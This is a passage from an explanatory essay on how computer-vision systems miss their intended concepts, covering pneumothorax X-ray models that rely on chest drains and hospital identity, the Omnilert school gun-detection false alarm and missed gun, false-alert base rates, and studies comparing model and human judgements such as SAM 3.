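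The 80% figure is also uncertain. If both groups were ranked against the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of their AUCs, weighted by group size. If 80% of the positive images showed drains, that would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, which is higher than the reported 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images from the same dataset, or 63%. That share would give an AUC of 0.88. The two studies may have used different test images, but by either figure, most of the positive cases had already been treated.

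### Recognising the hospital

Zech had earlier found a different shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, a lung infection, using 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels were positive for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. One network learned from NIH and Mount Sinai images together:

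| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which was not in the training data | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's alone because, in the combined set, the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others. Given a random pair of one pneumonia image and one other image, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would order them correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the rule does no better than chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.86, and the researchers measured 0.861.

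A separate network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. A network also distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients).

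The researchers tested whether the networks used such differences by drawing new training sets in which only the pneumonia rates varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia.

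Some of the difference in rates arose because the label "pneumonia" meant different things in the two halves of the training data. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, while the other two hospitals' labels were stricter.

Both studies tested older kinds of networks. Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a broad collection of images that can be adapted to particular tasks. The internal features of these models still contain information about where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier using those features achieved 86% accuracy in identifying the scanner's manufacturer from among 15, and 47% in identifying the institution from among 37. A model could use this information as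 a shortcut, but the result doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it.

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, 2025) compares models' performance with how probable each finding was before the X-ray, given the patient's clinical context. The models performed worse when Wang reweighted or matched the cases so that this context no longer predicted the label.

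### Do newer models still rely on drains?

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. These models diagnose an image by comparing it with phrases like "Chest No Findings". Five of the six detected pneumothorax better in images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that adjusts for how common the condition is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so it doesn't show that the problem is avoidable.

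Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference for MedCLIP, one of the same six models, after training a simple classifier on its features. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. But they seem to have ranked patients with drains only against each other. When everyone in a group has a drain, relying on drains can't improve the ranking, so this test could miss much of the effect. Software assigned the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five of those images, they found that it had missed a drain in three.

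The clearest recent test is Kina and Petersen's *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). They skewed their training data so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. They then tested the models on images where the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and on images where it was reversed, so that patients with a pneumothorax had no drain and patients without a pneumothorax had one.

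Their remedy adjusts the scores after training. If half of all the training images are positive, a pneumothorax is present in 75% of drained patients and 25% of the others, and the model builds these rates into its scores. To remove them, one can rescale the odds in each group:

new odds = old odds × (1 − π) / π

where π is the rate in that group. A drained patient with a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.5, or a score of 0.33. An undrained patient with a score of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which become 2, or a score of 0.67. The undrained patient now ranks higher. Kina and Petersen use a more flexible version of this correction, with these results:

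| Model | AUC where the drain matches, before and after | AUC where it contradicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.226 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet ranked the contradicting cases much worse than chance, so it had mostly learned to detect drains. The two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, also clearly relied on drains, but less. After the correction, these two models did better where the drain contradicted the diagnosis than where it agreed, which suggests that the correction went too far.

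The skewed training data makes these figures a poor estimate of how strong the effect is in hospitals, and each test used only 100 images. The correction also requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. In an emergency department where nobody has one, it would raise all the scores without changing their order. More cases would then exceed a fixed alarm threshold, but the model would be no better at telling a pneumothorax from a healthy lung.

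In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. A clinician told a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, that drains were a likely shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the NIH images, then balanced the training data and penalised the pneumothorax model for encoding drains. The share of false positives that were in patients with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. For patients without drains, the AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, and also improved in the other four test groups.

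The improvement carried over to other hospitals, which is encouraging. But at its default threshold, the model still missed about a third of the collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. The method also depends on someone identifying the shortcut in advance.

Vision-language models can fail in a simpler way, by missing the condition entirely. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-7B both missed all 432 pneumothorax cases in a sample from ChestX-ray14. Many of those patients presumably had drains, so a model that relied on drains would have found some of them. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

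*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two other models on 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without. One found 88% of the cases, but only 55% of its positive answers were correct, so it also flagged about 720 of the 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax. The other found 57% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 290 X-rays. These totals combine treated and untreated patients, so they don't show whether either model relied on chest drains.

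### Expert labels

Radiologists can label the images directly instead of having software extract labels from old reports. Taylor and colleagues had radiologists examine 13,292 X-rays, of which 3,107 showed a pneumothorax. This removes mistakes in reading the reports, but a radiologist asked whether an image shows a pneumothorax will still say yes for a treated patient. A model trained on these labels can therefore still learn to use chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, unless the labeling instructions also deal with treatment.

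Labelling drained patients as negative would match the intended concept better, but the network could then learn that a drain means no pneumothorax. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes a safer approach, in which the researchers excluded images with drains and used boxes to mark the position of each pneumothorax. Both of their systems reached an AUC above 0.94. A network can't learn the drain shortcut from such data, but it may behave unpredictably on later images that contain drains.

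Experts can also miss a pneumothorax that is barely visible on an X-ray. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) therefore used CT scans, which show the chest in cross-section, to decide which lungs were affected. This brings the specified concept closer to what is in the chest, but only for patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan.

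### Results by subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for medically important subgroups, much as pedestrian detection researchers report separate miss rates for children and adults. This takes less work than relabelling a training set because only the test images need extra labels. Another comparison, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, found the same pattern with the X-ray network CheXNet, which performed poorly on pneumothorax cases without chest tubes and notably better on cases with them.

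Some studies of newer software now report such results. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* gives separate results for patients with and without medical devices on the X-ray. At the more sensitive of two settings, the software found all the lung opacities (abnormally white areas) in patients with devices and 96.7% in the others. Doctors working without the software found 78.4% in patients with devices and 90.2% in the others. Devices seem to have made the task harder for the doctors but not for the software. The software may have used the devices as a clue, or patients with devices may have had more obvious disease.

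Subgroup reporting only reveals failures in groups that someone thought to separate, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups where failures occur don't always match the information hospitals record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by clustering the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few. The same method did not separate the important groups in a dataset of bone X-rays. A person also still has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

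### Harm to patients

The drain and hospital results all come from stored images, so any harm to patients is an inference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that a regulator might approve a model based on its overall score and that patients could be harmed as a result, but they report no such case. By contrast, investigators of the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco could link the software's errors to an injured person.

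The inference is reasonable, but the danger of a miss depends on how a hospital uses the software. If the software only reorders the queue, a radiologist will still read an X-ray it fails to flag, though perhaps later. A miss is more dangerous if doctors take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Studies of doctors using the software are closer to patient care than tests of the software alone. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, 18 readers examined 125 X-rays with and without AI assistance. All six groups of readers improved with it, especially the less experienced ones. Cırıl and colleagues studied emergency physicians' decisions in an online simulation. Neither design can show whether patients received treatment sooner.

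Better detection doesn't guarantee a better result, but a randomised trial can test whether it leads to one. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial with 93,326 X-rays in which software moved suspicious images to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Lung cancer develops much more slowly than a pneumothorax, so faster reading might matter more in an emergency.

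*Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a randomised trial of immediate alerts for pneumothorax and misplaced tubes in emergency and critical care. To test whether the system detects pneumothorax itself rather than the drain used to treat it, such a trial would need to report separately on patients who had no drain when the X-ray was taken.

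## Gun detection in schools

Many American schools run software that searches security camera video for guns. Its purpose is to stop armed attacks, a concept that depends on what someone means to do and so belongs to the fifth and highest level of abstraction. A camera can't record intentions, so the makers specify the visible shape of a gun instead. A false positive can bring armed police to a child, whereas one on an X-ray usually takes up some of a radiologist's time.

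### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, a system that works with a school's existing cameras. The company says that more than 600 schools use its technology (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

Omnilert's software scans video for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, an Omnilert employee looks at the image and either discards it or forwards it to the school with a short video clip. The company says this check can take as little as three seconds, and that one ordinary graphics card can process 55 camera streams at 15 frames a second.

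In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district's own safety staff then review the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that they either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

The makers give different descriptions of what their software detects. Omnilert (2026) refers to "visible firearms", and its competitor ZeroEyes (2026) to "visibly brandished weapons", including knives. In an earlier announcement, Omnilert claimed that its software recognises both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence", and invited people to try it at home with a real gun or a realistic toy. That invitation makes sense only if the software reacts to appearance.

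### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school district published all the times below except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026. International Business Times UK describes the lawsuit in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

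| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered Allen and three other students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. Allen told The Banner that he had put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived.

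An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. In findings from November 2025, reported by The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Most images of armed people show a hand gripping the gun, so the network may have learned the grip as a shortcut, as the X-ray networks learned chest drains, although neither account establishes this.

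The software gave the image a confidence of 90%, according to the lawsuit, and people then checked it twice. Omnilert's staff thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image within seconds. Two school safety officials and a police sergeant then recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The second group had more time, and they may also have been deciding whether to send the police, while Omnilert's staff were deciding whether the object could be a gun.

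### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

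The students' lawyer says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The inspector general's account seems more likely, since the students say in their lawsuit that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation notice. No court has ruled on the claims.

The principal also seems to have had doubts. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account of reporting by Ars Technica, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes later, the first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". If both accounts are right, the principal's doubt did not reach the officer.

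The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations, none of which changes the detector. A more direct fix would be to stamp "cancelled" across the linked image and video, so that anyone who opened them would see it.

### "Operated as designed"

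After the false alarm, two county councilmen called for a review of the system. Omnilert said "the system operated as designed". The district's superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*.

Whether Omnilert is right depends on the specification. If the specified concept is "a visible firearm", the alert was a false positive caused by an implementation gap. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones and hand tools, which supports this reading. But after the students sued, the company said it had built the system to send people "anything that could be a firearm", because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Under that wider specification,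 the system should send an alert for a crisp bag that looks like a gun.

The wider specification is defensible, but it makes safety depend on how people respond to alerts. The alert's design affected that response because it made the cancellation easy to miss. Omnilert's statement is therefore a better defence of the detector than of the whole system. In 2026 the company apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

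Allen and the other three students are Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. But a gun detector could make more false alarms about one group without any information about race, just as pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults without any rule about age. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test of bias.

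### The gun in Nashville

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, Omnilert's software had failed to detect a gun in a real attack. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student before killing himself.

The district and the company explained the failure differently. A district spokesman said the attacker was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible because of its position and the attacker's, and that the software had not failed to recognise it.

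These explanations call for different remedies. If the gun was in view but too small in the image, a higher-resolution camera might have been enough. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in earlier examples, a pistol 20 centimetres long spans 20 pixels at 10 metres but only 8 at 25 metres. If something hid the gun, the school needed a camera in another place.

In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. His complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. Omnilert blames the district's choice of which cameras would run the software, according to WPLN. The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed a second gun-detection system in its middle and high schools.

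Omnilert also points out that the same camera triggered alerts when police officers arrived with their guns drawn, which it takes as proof that the system was working. The system was working as specified, but the guns it detected belonged to officers who had come to help, and it had missed the attacker's gun.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if real guns are rare enough. Let G be the number of video clips in a year that show a gun and N the number that don't. Let s be the share of clips with a gun that lead to an alert, f the share of clips without one that the software wrongly flags, and r the share of those false flags that the company's reviewers forward. Then

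share of alerts that show a real gun = sG / (sG + rfN)

The following assumptions describe a district about the size of Baltimore County. Only the number of cameras and the 96% come from reports about the real system.

- The district has 7,000 cameras, each watching for 10 hours on 180 school days. Dividing the video into ten-second clips gives N ≈ 4.5 billion.
- The software wrongly flags one clip in 100,000.
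- Reviewers discard 96% of the false flags and forward every real gun.
- A gun comes into view ten times a year, and the software flags nine of them.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Real guns a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 45,360 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Forwarded to the school | 1,814 | 9 | 0.5% |

The software correctly classifies 99.999% of the clips without a gun, yet 99.98% of its flags are false. Detecting all ten guns would raise the share of real guns among forwarded alerts only from 0.49% to 0.55%. For half of the forwarded alerts to be real, the software would have to reduce its false flags by a factor of about 200.

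The inspector general's figures for Baltimore County show a similar pattern. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Of every 10,000 flags, 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require notifying the police. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day, close to the ten in the example.

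The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives. Matthews notes that this goes beyond the inspector general's finding, since some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica is correct if the system's job is to find gun shapes, even if nobody needs to call the police.

The 90% confidence in the Kenwood alert is better understood as a measure of how much the object resembled the guns in the training data than as the probability that Allen had a gun. If nine in ten objects with that score were guns, and most forwarded alerts had similar scores, the police would have been needed far more often than they were.

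### A gun and a threat

An object shaped like a gun doesn't always indicate an attack, because it may not be a gun, or it may be a gun that no one is using to threaten people. The table separates these two cases.

| Case | Looks like a gun on camera? | Is it a gun? | Is it a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp bag at Kenwood | yes, to the software | no | no |
| Realistic toy | yes | no | usually not |
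| Guard's pistol in its holster | partly | yes | no |
| Police officers' drawn guns at Antioch | yes | yes | not to the students |
| Pistol in an attacker's bag | no | yes | yes |

Better images or a better network could narrow the first gap, for example by picking up the printing on a crisp bag or the end of a barrel behind someone's fingers. But a good replica can produce the same pixels as a real gun, so no camera software can always tell them apart. Treating both as guns is sensible, because a person facing a replica can't tell the difference either.

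Even a perfect gun detector would leave the second gap. An Omnilert spokeswoman said the software had found guns "in places where they shouldn't be", in incidents ranging from show-and-tell to TikTok challenges, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). A school would want to know if a child brought a gun to show-and-tell, but that is a different emergency from a shooting. The software also can't warn of an attack while the gun is still in a bag.

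Rules can handle some of these cases. A district could have its reviewers dismiss alerts about uniformed guards, though an attacker could also wear a uniform. Omnilert, which claims to recognise violent behaviour, tries to narrow the gap by using posture as evidence, but the posture of a hand helped cause the false alarm at Kenwood.

### The case for the systems

A district can't pay enough people to watch 7,000 cameras, so without software most of the video is useful only after an attack. Omnilert's own figures add up to a delay of five or six seconds: a fraction of a second to detect a gun, three seconds for a person to check it, and two more to lock doors or call the police. The company says the attackers at Uvalde and Sandy Hook, like those in most school shootings, were outside and visible on camera. With that delay, a school would have more than 20 seconds to lock its doors if an attacker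 carried a rifle across a car park for half a minute, but no time if the attacker drew a pistol in a cafeteria and fired at once.

False alerts also take little staff time if people handle them properly. In the worked example, reviewing 1,814 false alerts at two minutes each would take three reviewers about 180 hours in total a year across a whole district. That is little work for a chance of stopping a massacre, so the low share of real alerts is not a decisive objection. The danger comes from the few false alerts that people mishandle. If one in 5,000 led to an armed response, the same district could expect such an incident about every three years.

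The human checks at Kenwood support both sides. The officials who reviewed the alert made the right decision quickly, but the system let the principal act on the alert without noticing that decision. This differs from the Austin case, in which a remote employee's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, the founder of VOLT AI, another maker of these systems, says such an incident would not happen with his product because a person investigates each flagged event before it reaches the school or an emergency dispatcher. Omnilert's staff had also checked the Kenwood image, so another check at that stage would not by itself prevent a repeat.

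It is harder to say how often these systems help. In its October 2025 statement, the Baltimore County district quoted a councilman who had heard of cases in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but described none of them. In 2023, Omnilert said its system had led to one arrest and had not yet faced an active shooter. ZeroEyes claims thousands of accurate detections and has a federal designation as an anti-terrorism technology, but neither provides a miss rate. The Baltimore County district still supported Omnilert in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

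The inspector general's figures come from outside the company, but they count alerts, so they can't show how many guns the software missed. Measuring that would require a staged test in which people carried real guns, replicas, phones and crisp bags past ordinary school cameras at different distances and in different light. Neither Omnilert nor ZeroEyes cites an independent test of this kind in the announcements quoted here. Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. But the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that its published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and districts. They may therefore reveal little about how Baltimore County's system performs.

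## Does the gap grow with abstraction?

The cases seem to support the claim that the gap widens with abstraction. Misnaming a colour is usually a nuisance, whereas a false gun alert brought armed police to a teenager. But each case had its own images, software and way of counting errors, so the differences may not come from abstraction. Two larger studies each use one method to compare many concepts, although neither measures abstraction in quite the sense used here.

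### Which image is the odd one out?

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared models with people on a task that needs no labels. A participant sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The researchers collected answers from 473 people about three kinds of triplet, all drawn from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

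- Class-boundary triplets have two images from one category and one from another, for example two dogs and a chair.
- Fine-grained triplets have three images from the same category, such as three dogs.
- Coarse-grained triplets have images from three different categories, perhaps a lizard, a fern and a lamp.

Five people judged each triplet. The researchers measured human agreement by comparing each person's choice with the majority choice of the other four. Random guessing would give 33% agreement.

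A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as more similar the more alike their lists are. The researchers found the most similar pair in each triplet, counted the remaining image as the model's choice, and compared it with the participants' majority choice.

They then trained models on human similarity judgements, starting with SigLIP, a large model that had learned from images and their captions. They adjusted its lists of numbers to fit the choices people had made in an earlier study of 1,854 objects. On new triplets from that study, its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, compared with 67% agreement between people. The adjusted SigLIP then judged ten million ImageNet triplets, and seven smaller models learned to reproduce its judgements. As a control, the same seven models also learned from the unadjusted SigLIP. The table gives averages over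 the seven models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, for comparison.

| Triplets | Agreement among people | Models before training | After training without human judgements | After training with them | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.3% |

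Before training, the models were 2.5 points below human agreement on class-boundary triplets and 17 points below it on coarse-grained ones, which fits the claim. The most extreme case was ViT-L, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It scored highest of the seven on class-boundary triplets, at 93.7%, but only 35.5% on coarse-grained ones, barely better than guessing.

Training with human judgements, however, eliminated the shortfall on coarse-grained triplets, leaving one only on fine-grained triplets. This training should not have helped so much if broad categories were inherently harder for networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the original shortfall to the usual training objectives, which reward separating close matches but do little to place lizards nearer to fish than to ferns. One model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar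 texture, colour or background. Human judgements accounted for only part of the improvement, since the control training without them produced 10 of the 23 points gained on coarse-grained triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of human agreement on these triplets without this training.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other by always giving the most common answer. If 70% of people choose one image and 30% choose another, such a model matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people match each other 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The researchers also scored the models against the majority of all five participants, which is a steadier target than the majority of four. The trained models' higher scores therefore show that they predict typical answers well, but not that they understand the categories better than people do.

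This study is weaker evidence about pedestrians or guns than its title suggests. Its levels differ in the breadth of the comparisons, and whether a lizard resembles a fern more than a lamp doesn't depend on law or anybody's intentions. People also agreed almost as little about three dogs as about three unrelated things, so difficulty did not rise steadily from specific to general comparisons. Several of the models were also trained on ImageNet's categories, which probably helped them on the class-boundary triplets.

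### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When labellers disagree, no detector can match all of them. Suppose they are unanimous about 90% of the objects in a test and split 60 to 40 on the rest. A detector that always gives the more common answer will match a randomly chosen labeller on 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% of the objects. No detector can do better unless it can predict which labeller marked each object. Trying to eliminate the mismatches on the remaining 4% would mean training the detector to reproduce accidents of labelling.

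*Label Convergence* (2024) describes a way to estimate this ceiling for object detectors. The method treats one labeller's marks as a detector's output and scores them against another labeller's, using mean average precision, the measure used in detector benchmarks. For images with more than two labellers, it uses Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of people, and relates the result to the precision score. An engineer can then compare a detector's published score directly with the ceiling.

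The ceiling on average precision can be low because the concept is vague, or because labellers agree that an object is a bicycle but draw its edges differently. Still, if people agree less about abstract concepts, detectors will score lower on them even where they have learned all they can from the labels. A fair comparison therefore needs both a human score and a model score for each kind of concept.

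### Concepts given as short phrases

Meta's SAM 3 makes such a comparison possible. The user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model outlines every matching object in an image or video (Carion, Gustafson et al., *SAM 3*, 2025). The phrase acts as the specification, but it has no rules for borderline cases. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, people differ on what counts as "large", and it is unclear whether "mirror" includes the frame.

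The training data covers four million different phrases. AI models generated candidate phrases and outlines, which people and other AI models checked. The data also includes "hard negatives", phrases that seem to fit an image but don't. In a smaller experiment, the researchers increased the number of hard negatives from none to 30 per image. The model became better at detecting whether an object was present, with its score rising from 0.44 to 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the quality of its outlines hardly changed. The model seems to learn the limits of a concept largely from examples that fall outside it.

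Ambiguous phrases caused a separate problem during training. If half of the labels follow one reading of a phrase and half follow another, the model minimises its training error by giving both readings 50% confidence, which produces conflicting outlines. Carion and colleagues therefore added two parallel branches and, for each example, trained only the branch whose answer was closer to the label. Each branch came to specialise in one reading, and another part of the model chose between them. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15%.

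The benchmark allows for ambiguity too. In the part used to compare SAM 3 with people, most phrases are hard negatives, which have only one label each because three would have cost too much. Three annotators worked independently on the other phrases, and there a model's answer counts against whichever annotator it fits best. The human score similarly uses the best-matching pair of annotators, with extra answers on a sample of the hard negatives. The combined score is

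score = 100 × F × C

where F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the outlines match and C is the measure of whether the object is present. SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people 72.8.

This allowance has a large effect. On the phrases with three annotators, the human score was 76.2 for the best-matching pairs but 55.5 for random pairs. That difference of about 21 points is larger than the 19-point gap between SAM 3 and people, so a study that handled ambiguity differently could report a very different gap for the same model.

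The results also vary between kinds of phrase:

| Kind of phrase or image | People | SAM 3 | SAM 3 as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes | 70.4 | 61.1 | 87% |
| Stock photographs | 64.3 | 53.7 | 84% |
| Sports equipment | 80.4 | 65.5 | 81% |
| General web images | 64.1 | 47.3 | 74% |
| Attributes, such as colours | 80.2 | 54.9 | 68% |
| Food and drink | 78.3 | 53.4 | 68% |
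| Common objects, such as "Jeep" or "ballot box" | 71.6 | 42.5 | 59% |

The attribute phrases test whether a model can tell a "pink rose" from a "red rose" or a "pink flamingo". Colour is at the lowest level of abstraction, and people agreed on these phrases nearly as much as on anything else in the table, but SAM 3 reached only 68% of the human score. It did better on sports equipment, a category defined by what things are for. A kettlebell has a distinctive shape, so a model can find one without knowing its purpose. The images for both groups came from the same web collection, which makes the comparison fairer, but the attribute phrases test more than colour because the model also has to connect the colour to the right object.

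SAM 3 does much worse on specialist terms. On a collection of 100 specialised datasets, its average precision depended heavily on how many examples it had seen:

| Examples used for extra training | Medical datasets | Average of all 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| Ten of each class | 25.7 | 36.5 |
| The full training sets | 52.5 | 61.6 |

Without examples, SAM 3's medical score was 17% of its average score, but full training raised that to 85%. Most of the medical shortfall therefore came from unfamiliar terms and images. The rest could come from abstraction or from images that are harder to read.

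With no extra training, SAM 3 scored 62.2 on a dataset of pistols from another collection, against an average of 61.0 for the 13 datasets in that collection. By this measure, pistols are about average in difficulty to detect, but a gun detector in a school cannot detect whether anyone intends to use the gun.

Carion and colleagues did not design SAM 3 for requests that require reasoning. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn such requests into simple phrases and check the resulting outlines, the combined system scored 74.0 on a benchmark where the best earlier result was 61.3. So for some abstract requests, the difficulty was in interpreting the words, and better language understanding reduced it.

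### The cases side by side

| Case | Level | Who fixes the concept | How people specified it | Where the gap lay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour names | 1 | ordinary speakers | named chips and photographs | vague borders, unknown light, learning | none documented |
| Traffic lights | 2, or 4 if the light must apply to the car | standards bodies and traffic law | limits for lamps, labelled images | the moon detected as a light (implementation) | unneeded slowing |
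| School-bus signals | 2 to 4 | state law | the company's unpublished rules | mostly driving rules and a remote employee's answer | illegal passes, no reported collisions |
| Pedestrians | 3 | ordinary usage, plus makers' choices | annotation rules that differ between datasets | wheelchair users left out (specification), children missed (implementation) | test dummies hit |
| Crash in Tempe | 3 | Uber | unpublished | wrong classes, and software that discarded past positions | one death |
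| Crash in San Francisco | 3 | Cruise | unpublished | lost track of a person, and a rule to pull over | a woman dragged under the car |
| Collapsed lungs | 4 | doctors | radiologists' reports, which included treated patients | treated patients in the labels (specification), reliance on chest drains (implementation) | inferred, none documented |
| Guns in schools | 5 | schools and police | the visible shape of a gun | gun shape instead of threat (specification), crisp bag flagged (implementation) | a teenager handcuffed, and a gun missed in a fatal attack |

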